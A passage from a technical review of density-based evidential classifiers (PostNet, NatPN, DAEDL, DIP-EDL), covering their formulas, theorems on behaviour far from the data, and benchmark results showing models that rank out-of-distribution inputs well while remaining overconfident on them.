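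Normalization limits the evidence over a whole region but not at any particular point. The region where the total evidence is at least t can have a volume of at most N/t, since a larger region would contain more than N units of evidence. For 50,000 training examples and t = 10, the limit is 5,000, which is the volume of a six-dimensional cube with sides of about 4.1. If batch normalization gives each coordinate a standard deviation of about one, such a cube reaches about two standard deviations from the centre in each direction and covers most of the training data. Normalization would therefore allow ten units of evidence throughout this area, including the gaps between classes. If the evidence in the gaps is low, it is because training has concentrated the density on the examples.

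The constraint also applies to the latent space, not the image space. The encoder maps a vast number of different images to nearly the same latent position, so they all get nearly the same evidence. An unfamiliar image gets little evidence only if the encoder puts it where the density is low.

### One density for all classes

PostNet has to evaluate a flow for every class, so its cost grows with the number of classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced these flows with a single one. Their model, NatPN, uses the latent vector z in two ways. A linear layer turns it into class probabilities χ_c, like those of a softmax classifier, and a flow gives the density p(z) of the training data as a whole. The evidence is

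n = N_H · p(z)

where N_H is the certainty budget. The class probabilities divide the evidence among the classes, so α_c = 1 + n · χ_c. The predicted probability is again a weighted average:

α_c/α₀ = (n · χ_c + C · (1/C)) / (n + C)

The same scheme works for predicting continuous quantities and counts, with other distributions replacing the Dirichlet. The prior is always a default prediction weighted by a small count, and the network's own prediction is weighted by n. With ten classes, NatPN is modestly faster than PostNet, processing a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images in 76 milliseconds rather than 89.

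PostNet computes class probabilities by comparing the densities of the classes. NatPN predicts them separately from the density, so it can give a class a probability near 1 even where the density is very low. Its class predictor is a linear layer on top of a piecewise linear encoder, and Hein and colleagues proved that such networks become ever more confident far from the data. NatPN's confidence on OOD inputs is therefore low only if n, the evidence computed from the density, is small.

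PostNet's budget is the number of training examples. NatPN's depends on the number of latent dimensions, H, because Charpentier and colleagues found that a larger budget helped the density cover the larger volumes of high-dimensional spaces. For example, the density at the centre of a standard Gaussian is 0.159 in two dimensions but only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ in sixteen. With a budget of 50,000, even an input at the centre of the training data would have just 0.02 units of evidence, and the model would predict nearly equal class probabilities for every input.

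A hyperparameter search selected the budget N_H from three values, e^(H/2), e^H and (4π)^(H/2). For sixteen dimensions, these are about 3,000, 8.9 million and 620 million, which give 0.001, 3.7 and 256 units of evidence at the centre of the standard Gaussian. A trained flow can be much more sharply peaked, so the evidence in a real model may be far higher. The designer chooses N_H, and the evidence no longer corresponds to a number of training examples.

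NatPN uses the same type of loss as PostNet and trains the encoder, the class predictor and the flow together. For most datasets, Charpentier and colleagues also trained the flow alone, both before and after the joint training, to maximize the density of the training data's latent vectors. This improved the uncertainty estimates for more complex flows and datasets.

Several NatPN models can form an ensemble by adding their evidence to one shared prior. The ensemble returns to the prior only if its members' total evidence is small. *Graph Posterior Network* (2021), by members of the same group, adapts posterior networks to classify nodes in a graph.

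### What happens far from the data

Charpentier and colleagues proved that NatPN's evidence disappears if an input is scaled up far enough. For almost every input x,

p(f(δx)) → 0 as δ → ∞

and so n approaches zero and the prediction approaches the prior. The theorem has three conditions:

- The encoder is a ReLU network.
- In each of the network's linear regions, the rows of the matrix that describes the encoder are linearly independent, which means that no latent coordinate is constant or a combination of the others.
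- The density has bounded derivatives, so it cannot change arbitrarily fast.

As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the scaled input eventually stays in one region. From then on, the latent vector moves in a straight line at constant speed. Because the rows are independent, this speed is nonzero for all but exceptional inputs, so the latent vector's distance from the origin grows without bound.

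The density must then approach zero. If it kept returning to some fixed height arbitrarily far out, its bounded derivatives would prevent it from dropping immediately around those points, so each would be surrounded by a region containing at least a fixed amount of probability. There would be infinitely many such regions, and their total probability would exceed one. For Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, the result also follows directly from their formulas, without the condition on the derivatives.

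Moving an input along a ray that drives a softmax classifier's confidence to 1 thus returns NatPN to its prior. The latent vector leaves the region where the density is concentrated, so the weight on the class predictor falls to zero. The predictor's growing confidence cannot offset this, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The theorem gives no bound on the evidence at any finite distance. Suppose there are ten classes and the class predictor is certain of one of them. With evidence n, the model's confidence is (1 + n)/(10 + n), which is below 0.2 only if n is below 1.25. The theorem implies that the evidence eventually falls that low on almost every ray, but the input might have to be scaled by a factor of 2 or 2 million. The density can also rise before it falls.

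The theorem also doesn't cover the usual OOD tests, because pixel values are bounded and a picture of a shoe is not a scaled-up picture of a digit. The test closest to the theorem takes a model trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 and gives it images with values from 0 to 255. NatPN separates these images from ordinary ones almost perfectly, which is consistent with the theorem, but this result only concerns ranking on inputs 255 times larger than normal.

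### Density as a temperature

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, add the density only after training. Their model, DAEDL, starts from the evidential deep learning of Sensoy and colleagues. Yoon and Kim object to the prior count of one in that method. With three classes and evidence of 1, 0 and 0, the class probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, even if the input is a typical training example. They therefore remove the prior count and use the exponential of each class score as its concentration. Writing v_c for the score of class c, the concentrations during training are

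α_c = e^(v_c)

which is how Malinin and Gales read an ordinary softmax classifier, so the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is the softmax of the scores. The loss is unchanged from evidential deep learning. Yoon and Kim also apply spectral normalization to the encoder. This limits how far each layer can stretch distances, so that a small, meaningless change to an image does not move its features very far.

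When training is complete, they fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, using the class's mean and covariance. This is Gaussian discriminant analysis, which Mukhoti and colleagues had also used to estimate density without further training. The overall density p(z) is the sum of the Gaussians, weighted by class size. Its logarithm is then rescaled:

s(x) = (log p(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

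Here d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest log-densities among the training examples. Values of s below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. At prediction time, the model multiplies every class score by s before taking the exponential:

α_c = e^(s · v_c)

This is the same as dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/s that varies from input to input. At s = 1 the prediction is the ordinary softmax, and at s = 0 every concentration is 1 and every class has the same probability. Suppose there are ten classes and one score is 7 higher than the other nine:

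| s | Gap between the scores after scaling | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction becomes uniform as the distance between the input and the training data grows without limit. The formula for s also makes the prediction exactly uniform at finite distances, for any input whose density is no higher than the lowest density among the training examples. NatPN's theorem does not offer this finite-distance result. However, a single outlier in the training set can set this threshold, and the prediction for an OOD input above it keeps some of its confidence. The loss of confidence is also gradual because s depends on the logarithm of the density. If the training log-densities range from −400 to 100, an input at −150 has an s of 0.5, even though its density is e²⁵⁰ times lower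 than the highest training density.

DAEDL has no certainty budget, because s, unlike the Gaussian density, does not integrate to one, and it changes the exponent instead of multiplying a count. Far from the data, the concentrations return to 1, so the model defaults to the same flat distribution as PostNet. Yoon and Kim interpret the model as having an "improper" prior with a count of zero for every class, but that would require the concentrations to return to 0.

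### Training the density and the classifier separately

The ideal concentrations in evidential deep learning are α + ν · p(y|x), where α represents the prior counts and ν is a user-set constant that gives every input the same amount of evidence. DIP-EDL, the model of Carlotti and colleagues, keeps α but replaces ν.

To find a better value for ν, they consider a small neighbourhood of x. Among n training examples, the expected number in the neighbourhood is proportional to n · p(x), and the expected number with label y is proportional to n · p(x) · p(y|x). If the volume of the neighbourhood serves as the unit, these are the counts that a Bayesian would add to the prior. The concentrations of DIP-EDL are therefore

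α + n · p(x) · p(y|x)

with one model for the density p(x) and another for the class probabilities p(y|x).

PostNet uses the opposite factorization, n · p(y) · p(x|y), with the latent vector in place of x. By Bayes' theorem, the two products are equal when all the probabilities are exact. They differ in practice because a model has to learn the factors, and learning one density and one classifier is a different task from learning a density for every class. NatPN had already combined a single density with a class predictor, but it trained them jointly and used a budget that depends on the latent dimension.

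Carlotti and colleagues train DIP-EDL's classifier and density model independently, so each can use any loss suited to its task. The classifier need not be a neural network, since no gradients have to pass between the two parts. It could be a random forest, for example.

They prove that the resulting Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as the training set grows, if both parts converge to the correct values. The mean for class y can be written as

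(α_y/n + p(x) · p(y|x)) / (α₀/n + p(x))

where α_y and α₀ here are the prior count for the class and the total prior count. As n grows, the prior terms disappear and p(x) cancels, leaving p(y|x). The variance shrinks too, because the total evidence grows in proportion to n. The result requires p(x) to be greater than zero, so it describes what happens at inputs that the data-generating process can produce. It does not limit the confidence on OOD inputs for a training set of a given size.

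The formula uses the density of the input itself, but Carlotti and colleagues used that density only for digits, where they fitted a flow to the 784 pixel values. For CIFAR-10, they first trained a classifier and then fitted one Gaussian per class to its 640 features, as in DAEDL. They did the same for the astronomical spectra, with 32 features. In both cases the density depends on the classifier's features, but the classifier's training does not depend on the density.

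The implementation also changes the density before using it. In a space with many dimensions, log-densities can be below −1,000, and their exponentials are too small for a computer to represent. Carlotti and colleagues therefore standardize the log-densities by subtracting their mean m over the training set and dividing by their standard deviation σ. The evidence becomes

n · exp((log p(x) − m)/σ)

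An input whose log-density equals the training mean now has n units of evidence, which is 40,000 for the CIFAR-10 model. Dividing by the standard deviation σ also raises the density to the power 1/σ, which compresses differences in density if σ is greater than 1. If σ is 50, for example, an input with a density e⁵⁰ times lower than that of a typical training example would have only 2.7 times less evidence.

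After this step, the standardized density no longer integrates to one, so n is not the total evidence and the interpretation as a local count of examples is lost. The order of the inputs stays the same, and so does the growth of the evidence with n. The four constructions therefore share the idea that evidence should follow density, but they differ in whether the evidence has a fixed total:

| Model | Density | What multiplies it | What is trained jointly |
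|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | One flow per class in the latent space | Number of training examples in the class | Encoder and flows |
| NatPN | One flow in the latent space | A budget that grows with the latent dimension, divided by class probabilities | Encoder, class predictor and flow, usually with extra training of the flow alone |
| DAEDL | One Gaussian per class in the feature space, with the log-density rescaled to between 0 and 1 | The class scores, inside the exponential | Encoder and classifier, with the density fitted afterwards |
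| DIP-EDL | A flow on pixels or one Gaussian per class on features, with standardized log-densities | Total number of training examples, divided by class probabilities | Nothing: the classifier and the density are trained separately |

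## Measured cases of good ranking with high confidence

All four constructions should return to the prior on unfamiliar inputs, but most experiments have tested only whether the models assign less evidence to such inputs than to familiar ones. Carlotti and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of both properties. Their PostNet, trained on handwritten digits, separated the digits from handwritten Japanese characters with an AUROC of 0.960, but its average top probability on the characters was at least 0.59. Earlier evaluations of PostNet included few measurements that could have revealed this high confidence.

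### The original evaluation of PostNet

Charpentier and colleagues tested PostNet on two tabular datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five random splits of each, and reported three kinds of scores. Their "confidence calibration" score is the AUPR for separating correct predictions from wrong ones, so it measures ranking. Their Brier score compares class probabilities with true labels, so it covers only ID data. For OOD detection they used the AUPR with ID inputs as positives, ranking the inputs once by top class probability and once by total concentration α₀. None of these scores would change if PostNet became more confident on every OOD input, as long as the inputs kept their order.

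The hardest image test by Charpentier and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images with SVHN house numbers. The models in the results below all use the same VGG16 network as their encoder or classifier. Dropout and ensembles have no α₀, so for these methods they ranked inputs by how much the predicted probability varied between dropout passes or between the networks in the ensemble.

| Model | Share of CIFAR-10 used for training | Accuracy | AUPR, by top probability | AUPR, by α₀ or variance |
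|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 60% | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.777 |
| Dropout | 60% | 0.828 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Prior network, with noise as its OOD examples | 60% | 0.648 | 0.536 | 0.494 |
| PostNet | 79% | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.756 |
| Ensemble | 79% | 0.913 | 0.801 | 0.751 |

Random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.32 in the first three rows and 0.28 in the last two, because the house numbers outnumber the CIFAR-10 test images. PostNet ranks far better than both chance and the other single networks. The ensemble does slightly better than PostNet when the ranking uses top probability. PostNet's α₀ ranks no better than its top probability, so the separate measure of evidence did not improve the ranking on this pair of datasets.

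The ranking also depends on the encoder. Ranking by α₀ gave an AUPR of 0.577 with a simple convolutional network, 0.671 with AlexNet, 0.777 with VGG16 and 0.723 with a ResNet. Accuracy rose in that order, from 79% to 88%, so a more accurate PostNet does not necessarily rank OOD inputs better.

On digits the results were higher and closer together. Against K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in MNIST format, ranking by α₀ gave PostNet an AUPR of 0.946, compared with 0.965 for the ensemble. Against images of clothing, PostNet had 0.972 and the ensemble 0.968. PostNet's advantage was largest on tabular data. In Segment, a dataset of image regions described by 18 attributes, Charpentier and colleagues left the class "sky" out of training, and PostNet detected it with an AUPR of 0.98, compared with 0.58 for the ensemble.

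In the extreme test, which used house-number images with pixel values up to 255, several competing methods had an AUPR of 0.178, the lowest value possible with this mix of inputs. They were more certain about practically every out-of-range image than about any CIFAR-10 image. PostNet's AUPR, using α₀ as the score, was between 0.99 and 1 with all four encoders.

### Entropy and corrupted images

Charpentier and colleagues examined the size of the class probabilities on OOD images in only one part of the original evaluation, where they plotted histograms of the entropy of PostNet's predictions (at most 2.30 for ten classes). They describe the entropy as low on CIFAR-10, high on house numbers and close to the maximum on house numbers with out-of-range pixel values. The histograms for a digit model tested on clothing look similar.

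The histograms are evidence in PostNet's favour. They make near-certainty on most house numbers unlikely, because it would have produced low entropies. But Charpentier and colleagues give no averages, and a prediction can have fairly high entropy and still be confident. If the top class has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.79, more than three quarters of the maximum. The histograms therefore do not rule out top probabilities several times the prior of 0.10.

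On a toy problem with 1,500 points from three Gaussian clusters in the plane, PostNet had high epistemic uncertainty everywhere except near the clusters, whereas the other Dirichlet models were overconfident away from the data. Charpentier and colleagues also gradually blended pairs of digit images. In the middle of each blend, where the image was no longer a proper digit, the evidence fell and the class probabilities became more balanced. The toy problem has only two input dimensions, though, and a blend of a 5 and a 4 lies between two clusters in the training data.

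The PostNet paper also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five strengths, and compared the average α₀ at each strength with its value at the weakest. This ratio fell more for PostNet than for any other model, while several of the others stayed equally confident as their accuracy dropped. The paper bases its claim of good calibration under dataset shift on this result. However, the ratio compares amounts of evidence, which can fall a long way without much effect on confidence. Corrupted images also keep their correct labels, so confidence should fall in line with accuracy, and the average α₀ doesn't show whether PostNet's does.

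### Ordering errors under corruption

Postels and colleagues used the same kind of corrupted images to test whether single-pass methods are less certain about wrong predictions than about correct ones. They used a ResNet-50 network for every method and trained each one five times.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, PostNet's uncertainty separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.782 for the entropy of an ordinary softmax network, 0.850 for an ensemble and 0.866 for dropout. On a measure of how well uncertainty sorts the predictions, PostNet scored 0.676, slightly below the softmax network's 0.708 and well below the 0.83 of dropout and the ensemble. Both PostNet and the softmax network were 88.2% accurate on clean images, so a weaker classifier does not explain the result.

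PostNet's average evidence can fall as image quality declines even when the evidence on individual images is a mediocre guide to which predictions are wrong. Postels and colleagues suggest that this is because an image's position in feature space reflects much besides whether the prediction is correct. For example, an unusual image can still be easy to classify.

They conclude that such methods detect OOD inputs well but order their errors poorly. The results for PostNet support only the second claim, because the table of OOD detection results doesn't include it. Even for the methods in that table, the first claim is only partly true. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as OOD inputs, two methods that fit Gaussians to a network's features had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.916, but a third, the Deep Deterministic Uncertainty of Mukhoti and colleagues, had only 0.663. An ensemble had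 0.937.

Postels and colleagues also left PostNet out of their tests on street scenes, where a model has to label every pixel, because they found its joint training too unstable for this task. PostNet's flows need a latent space of at most about ten dimensions. This limit had already lowered accuracy on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, where PostNet reached 52% and the softmax network 61%.

### The 2026 benchmark

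Carlotti and colleagues measured ranking and OOD confidence on the same trained models. Their paper has two versions. The first compares five evidential models, none of which sees OOD data during training: EDL (the evidential deep learning of Sensoy and colleagues), R-EDL (a variant that tunes the weight of the prior on validation data), PostNet, DAEDL and their own DIP-EDL. Every figure is an average over four runs. These are the results for models trained on MNIST:

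| Model | Accuracy | ID Brier score | K-MNIST: AUROC | K-MNIST: OOD Brier score | Omniglot: AUROC | Omniglot: OOD Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 0.917 | 0.189 | 0.912 | 0.057 | 0.920 | 0.019 |
| R-EDL | 0.994 | 0.011 | 0.973 | 0.176 | 0.988 | 0.073 |
| PostNet | 0.993 | 0.012 | 0.960 | 0.492 | 0.994 | 0.282 |
| DAEDL | 0.994 | 0.023 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| DIP-EDL | 0.995 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

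PostNet is the clear case of good ranking with high confidence. In 96% of pairs, it was more uncertain about the Japanese character than about the digit, but its OOD Brier score of 0.492 is more than half the maximum of 0.9. On Omniglot, the ranking was almost perfect, but the score of 0.282 implies an average top probability between 0.38 and 0.60. Some resemblance between Japanese characters and digits could hardly justify an average this far above 0.10 on two different sets of characters, though it might justify a lean towards one class.

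Better ranking does not imply better calibration in this table. PostNet separates K-MNIST from MNIST better than EDL does, but its OOD Brier score is almost nine times higher. However, EDL's low OOD score is less impressive because the model also has low confidence on MNIST digits. Its accuracy on them is 92%, which is poor for MNIST, and its ID Brier score is more than ten times PostNet's.

DAEDL and DIP-EDL, which also base evidence on density, come very close to uniform predictions on both sets of characters. High OOD confidence is therefore not an inevitable result of using density. On CIFAR-10, though, both of them have it:

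| Model | Accuracy | ID Brier score | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: OOD Brier score | SVHN: AUROC | SVHN: OOD Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 0.814 | 0.331 | 0.818 | 0.065 | 0.877 | 0.024 |
| R-EDL | 0.896 | 0.172 | 0.736 | 0.117 | 0.758 | 0.074 |
| PostNet | 0.820 | 0.257 | 0.781 | 0.453 | 0.823 | 0.422 |
| DAEDL | 0.889 | 0.174 | 0.834 | 0.413 | 0.860 | 0.392 |
| DIP-EDL | 0.918 | 0.133 | 0.813 | 0.633 | 0.915 | 0.549 |

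PostNet ranks inputs only moderately well on CIFAR-10, so these results are a weaker example of the pattern than its MNIST results. In the second version of the paper, its AUROCs are 0.769 and 0.776, with OOD Brier scores of about 0.46 and 0.47. An average top probability above 0.5 on house numbers is also higher than one might expect from the entropy histograms of Charpentier and colleagues, though the two could be consistent.

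DIP-EDL is the clearest example on this dataset. It has the best AUROC on house numbers but the worst OOD Brier score, which corresponds to an average top probability between 0.65 and 0.80.

DAEDL gives an exactly uniform prediction, which scores 0, for any input whose density is no higher than the lowest in the training set. No input can score above 0.9, so the average of 0.413 on CIFAR-100 means that at least 46% of those images had a higher density than the lowest-density training image.

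R-EDL, which uses no density, is almost the reverse of DIP-EDL. It ranks worst on both OOD sets, but its predictions there are fairly close to uniform. It is more confident on ID images, where its Brier score is about the same as DAEDL's. That score implies an average top probability of at least 0.60 on CIFAR-10 images, while its OOD Brier score implies at most 0.36 on house numbers. Its class probabilities therefore differ clearly between the two sets on average, even though its AUROC is only 0.758.

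### Which score the ranking uses

The apparent contradiction in R-EDL's results would disappear if the AUROC was computed from an output other than the class probabilities. Carlotti and colleagues say the AUROC tests whether OOD inputs get higher uncertainty, but higher uncertainty could mean lower α₀, lower top probability or higher entropy.

Experiments that removed parts of DIP-EDL imply that its AUROC was computed from α₀ or a function of it. Without its classifier, DIP-EDL predicts equal class probabilities for every input, so neither the top probability nor the entropy could rank inputs, yet the AUROC on K-MNIST was 0.9998. Without its density, DIP-EDL gives every input the same α₀, and the AUROC fell to about 0.5 although the class probabilities still varied.

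If they used α₀ for PostNet too, the 0.960 measures how well the evidence ranks inputs, and the 0.492 describes the class probabilities computed from that evidence. This is the comparison that matters for posterior networks. The AUROCs then would not show how well a user could detect OOD inputs from the class probabilities alone. For PostNet on house numbers, Charpentier and colleagues found that detection from α₀ and detection from the class probabilities give similar results.

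### Models without a density

Models that are not density-based can also be highly confident on out-of-distribution inputs that they rank well. R-EDL shows a milder form of this pattern on K-MNIST, where its AUROC is 0.973 and its average top probability is between 0.28 and 0.50. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax digit classifier shows a stronger form on Omniglot characters. PostNet ranked those characters better and was less confident about them, but the two experiments used different networks and may have prepared the characters differently.

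The second version of the benchmark adds Re-EDL, a successor to R-EDL, and two standard methods that average predictions. Dropout averages 50 passes through a network that randomly switches off some of its units each time, and the ensemble averages the predictions of five networks. Carlotti and colleagues found the gap between ranking and confidence in these methods too. Averaging lowers confidence only where the predictions disagree, so it does not guarantee a return to the prior either.

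Unlike a softmax network, PostNet has a mechanism for returning to equal probabilities as its evidence falls. Its evidence must be lower for unfamiliar characters, because α₀ ranks them well, but it does not fall far enough to bring the class probabilities near 0.10.

### The reverse pattern on spectra

The second version also includes a test on spectra of galaxies and quasars, with stars as OOD inputs. PostNet detected the stars barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53), but its predictions on them were close to uniform. Its OOD Brier score was only 0.03, which with two classes means an average top probability of at most 0.62.

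This could happen in two ways. PostNet may have assigned little evidence to every spectrum, which would make its predictions for galaxies and quasars uncertain too. Or the encoder may have placed the stars where the two classes overlap, giving them plenty of evidence split almost equally between galaxy and quasar, as if they were ambiguous members of those classes. The two numbers are compatible with either explanation, and neither would mean that PostNet had detected that the stars were out of distribution.

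The encoder may have contributed to PostNet's poor ranking. PostNet had no official architecture for spectra, so Carlotti and colleagues gave it a linear encoder, while DIP-EDL used a convolutional network designed for classifying spectra. The test is therefore weak evidence about how PostNet would perform on spectra with a suitable encoder.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

The variation between runs is too small to explain the main result, even with only four runs. PostNet's OOD Brier score on K-MNIST was 0.492, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs, which puts it very far from both zero and R-EDL's 0.176. Smaller differences are less reliable. On house numbers, PostNet scored 0.422 and DAEDL scored 0.392, with standard deviations of 0.034 and 0.040, so their order could easily change with more runs.

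Carlotti and colleagues gave EDL, dropout and the ensembles the same network as DIP-EDL, but left PostNet, DAEDL, R-EDL and Re-EDL with the architectures from their official implementations. Comparing PostNet with DIP-EDL therefore mixes the effect of the evidence formula with that of the network. The network's effect may be large. Between the two versions of the paper, DIP-EDL's CIFAR-10 classifier changed from a ResNet-18 to a much wider network, and accuracy rose from 92% to 95%. The AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.915 to 0.969, and the OOD Brier score fell from 0.549 to 0.103. On CIFAR-100 images, the Brier score fell from 0.633 to 0.330, which is still high for a model with an AUROC of 0.90.

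Differences between architectures affect claims about which model is better calibrated, but not the claim that a given model ranks well and is overconfident. PostNet's ranking and confidence results, for example, come from the same trained networks.

The PostNet tested on CIFAR-10 may have been trained too poorly to be representative, which is a serious concern. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 90% in the original paper on a similar amount of training data and 88% for Postels and colleagues. A better-trained PostNet might rank OOD images better, and nobody has published an OOD Brier score for one. The concern mostly disappears on MNIST, where the model reached 99.25% accuracy, compared with the 99.28% that Charpentier and colleagues reported. The ID Brier scores are also close, and both groups used radial flows in a six-dimensional latent space. The strongest evidence for the gap therefore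 comes from the MNIST model, which matches the original more closely.

Carlotti and colleagues were also comparing their own method with its competitors, and authors tend to tune their own models more carefully. EDL's 92% on MNIST looks like a sign of this, since DIP-EDL reached 99.5% with the same type of network. EDL's standard deviation of five percentage points suggests that at least one run trained badly. DAEDL may also have been tuned less carefully. In *GEM-FI*, Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) list DAEDL with an accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 0.893 on house numbers, while Carlotti and colleagues obtained 88.9% and 0.860.

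The OOD Brier score does not favor DIP-EDL, which had the worst scores of all five models on CIFAR-10 in the first version of the paper. Carlotti and colleagues reported this result and discussed it at length, so it seems unlikely that they chose the measure to put rival models at a disadvantage.

The averages also don't show how PostNet's confidence varies between inputs, which matters for a system that acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Carlotti and colleagues published confidence histograms for DIP-EDL but not for PostNet.

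### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have compared PostNet's class probabilities on OOD inputs with the uniform distribution, so the estimate of the gap comes from a single benchmark. Charpentier and colleagues published entropy histograms suggesting that PostNet is less confident on images of house numbers than the benchmark implies, but they didn't report averages. Postels and colleagues used PostNet's evidence only to rank its errors.

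A second group, Mohammed and colleagues, found some qualitative evidence of overconfidence in DAEDL. They trained it on two interlocking crescents of points and placed a separate OOD cluster nearby. DAEDL's uncertainty reflected distance from the training data better than EDL's did, but could still be too low in parts of the OOD region. Like Carlotti and colleagues, they were comparing DAEDL with a method of their own. Their main results for OOD images are again only AUPR and AUROC.

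Neither the benchmark nor the tests by Postels and colleagues included NatPN. Its single density and larger certainty budget could make it more or less confident than PostNet on OOD inputs, so NatPN's confidence can't be inferred from PostNet's results.

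## The scale of the evidence as an explanation

PostNet assigns less evidence to handwritten Japanese characters than to digits, but often still too much for its class probabilities to return to the prior. One possible explanation is that PostNet ranks inputs correctly by total evidence but overestimates the amount for all of them. Multiplying every input's evidence by the same constant does not change the ranking, so one cannot tell from the ranking that the constant is too large. The constant does affect confidence, because the prior counts stay fixed.

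### One ranking, many confidences

Suppose a posterior network has ten classes, each with 6,000 training examples and a prior count of 1. The density of the predicted class is 10 on every ID input and 0.01 on every OOD input, and the other classes have negligible density. The evidence is then 60,000 on ID inputs and 60 on OOD inputs. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the confidence on OOD inputs is 61/70, or about 0.87. It is this high because the evidence on OOD inputs, though a thousand times lower than on ID inputs, is still six times the total prior count of 10.

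Multiplying all the evidence by a constant gives these results:

| Constant | Evidence on ID inputs | Confidence on ID inputs | Evidence on OOD inputs | Confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000,000 | 1.000 | 6,000 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 1.000 | 60 | 0.871 |
| 1/64 | 938 | 0.991 | 0.94 | 0.177 |
| 1/6,000 | 10 | 0.550 | 0.01 | 0.101 |

The AUROC is 1 in every row. With a constant of 100, the model's uncertainty is negligible on every input, and with 1/6,000 it is high even on typical training examples. With 1/64, it is low on in-distribution inputs and high on out-of-distribution inputs, as it should be.

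Rescaling the evidence preserves the ranking only if inputs are ranked by total concentration α₀, but a ranking by top probability can change. Suppose input A has 1,000 units of evidence, 60% of them for one class, and input B has 10 units, all for one class. The top probabilities are 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. With ten times the evidence, B ranks above A. B's top probability rises to 0.92 because it was low only for lack of evidence, while A's stays at 0.60 because its evidence is still split between classes.

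A larger training set has the same effect as a larger constant. If the densities in the example stay the same, confidence on OOD inputs is 0.44 with 600 training examples per class, 0.87 with 6,000 and 0.985 with 60,000. This increase would be reasonable if the density of 0.01 were correct, because a larger training set would then contain more examples from that region. But if the true density there is zero, the model multiplies an estimation error by the number of examples. To keep confidence on OOD inputs at or below 0.2, the estimated density must not exceed 1.25 divided by the number of examples in the class, so the density model has to become more accurate in empty regions as the training set grows.

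### How far apart the densities must be

When all the evidence supports one of C classes, a confidence of q requires evidence of

(Cq − 1)/(1 − q)

With ten classes, a confidence of at least 0.99 on ID inputs requires at least 890 units of evidence, and a confidence of at most 0.20 on OOD inputs allows at most 1.25. ID inputs must therefore receive at least 890/1.25 = 712 times as much evidence as OOD inputs. Multiplying both amounts by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so if the classes are equally large, the density must also be at least 712 times as high on ID inputs, although perfect ranking only requires it to be higher.

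In the example the densities differ by a factor of 1,000, so only a narrow range of constants works, from about 1/67 to 1/48. If they differed by a factor of 10, the ranking would still be perfect, but no constant would work. A constant that gave the ID inputs their 890 units would give the OOD inputs 89, for a confidence of 0.91. A constant that limited the OOD inputs to 1.25 units would give the ID inputs only 12.5, for a confidence of 0.60.

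Changing the prior does not help either. Using k prior counts per class instead of one gives the same class probabilities as dividing all the evidence by k, so the required ratio is still 712. The ratio does depend on the target confidences and the number of classes. For confidences of 0.90 on ID inputs and 0.30 on OOD inputs, it is only 28. With a hundred classes, a confidence of 0.99 on ID inputs and twice the prior probability on OOD inputs, it is about 9,600.

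A Gaussian density can fall by a factor of 712 over a short distance. In six dimensions, a typical example from a standard Gaussian lies about 2.4 units from the centre, and the density is 712 times lower at a distance of 4.4. But about 5% of the ID inputs lie beyond a distance of 3.5, where the density is already 27 times lower than at a typical example. For the model to be 99% confident at that distance and close to the prior on OOD inputs, the OOD inputs would have to lie beyond 5.1.

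The requirement thus concerns the least dense ID inputs and the densest OOD inputs, not the averages. If the AUROC is below 1, some OOD inputs have more evidence than some ID inputs, and no scaling constant can reverse the order of those pairs.

### From evidence to the OOD Brier score

With a total evidence of E, PostNet, NatPN and DIP-EDL give the learned class probabilities a weight of w = E/(C + E) and the uniform distribution the rest. The prediction therefore lies w times as far from the uniform distribution as the learned probabilities do. Since the OOD Brier score is the square of that distance,

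OOD Brier score = w² · (OOD Brier score of the learned class probabilities)

The evidence controls the first factor, and the classifier's own overconfidence determines the second.

This gives a lower limit on PostNet's evidence for the Japanese characters, the clearest measured case. Its average OOD Brier score on them was 0.492. The learned class probabilities cannot score above 0.9, so the average of w² was at least 0.547. An image with less evidence than the ten prior counts has a w² below 0.25, so at least 39% of the characters must have had more than ten units of evidence. We cannot tell from this limit how much more they had, or whether dividing all the evidence by some constant would have brought them near the prior without making the model's predictions on digits uncertain.

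### Scaling the evidence of a trained model

Carlotti and colleagues tested the effect of scale directly, though on their own DIP-EDL and not on PostNet. They multiplied the evidence by constants from 0.1 to 10 and left the classifier and the density alone. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, they measured the following Brier scores:

| Constant | ID Brier score | OOD Brier score on CIFAR-100 | OOD Brier score on SVHN |
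|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.289 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.321 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.352 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.391 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.419 | 0.199 |

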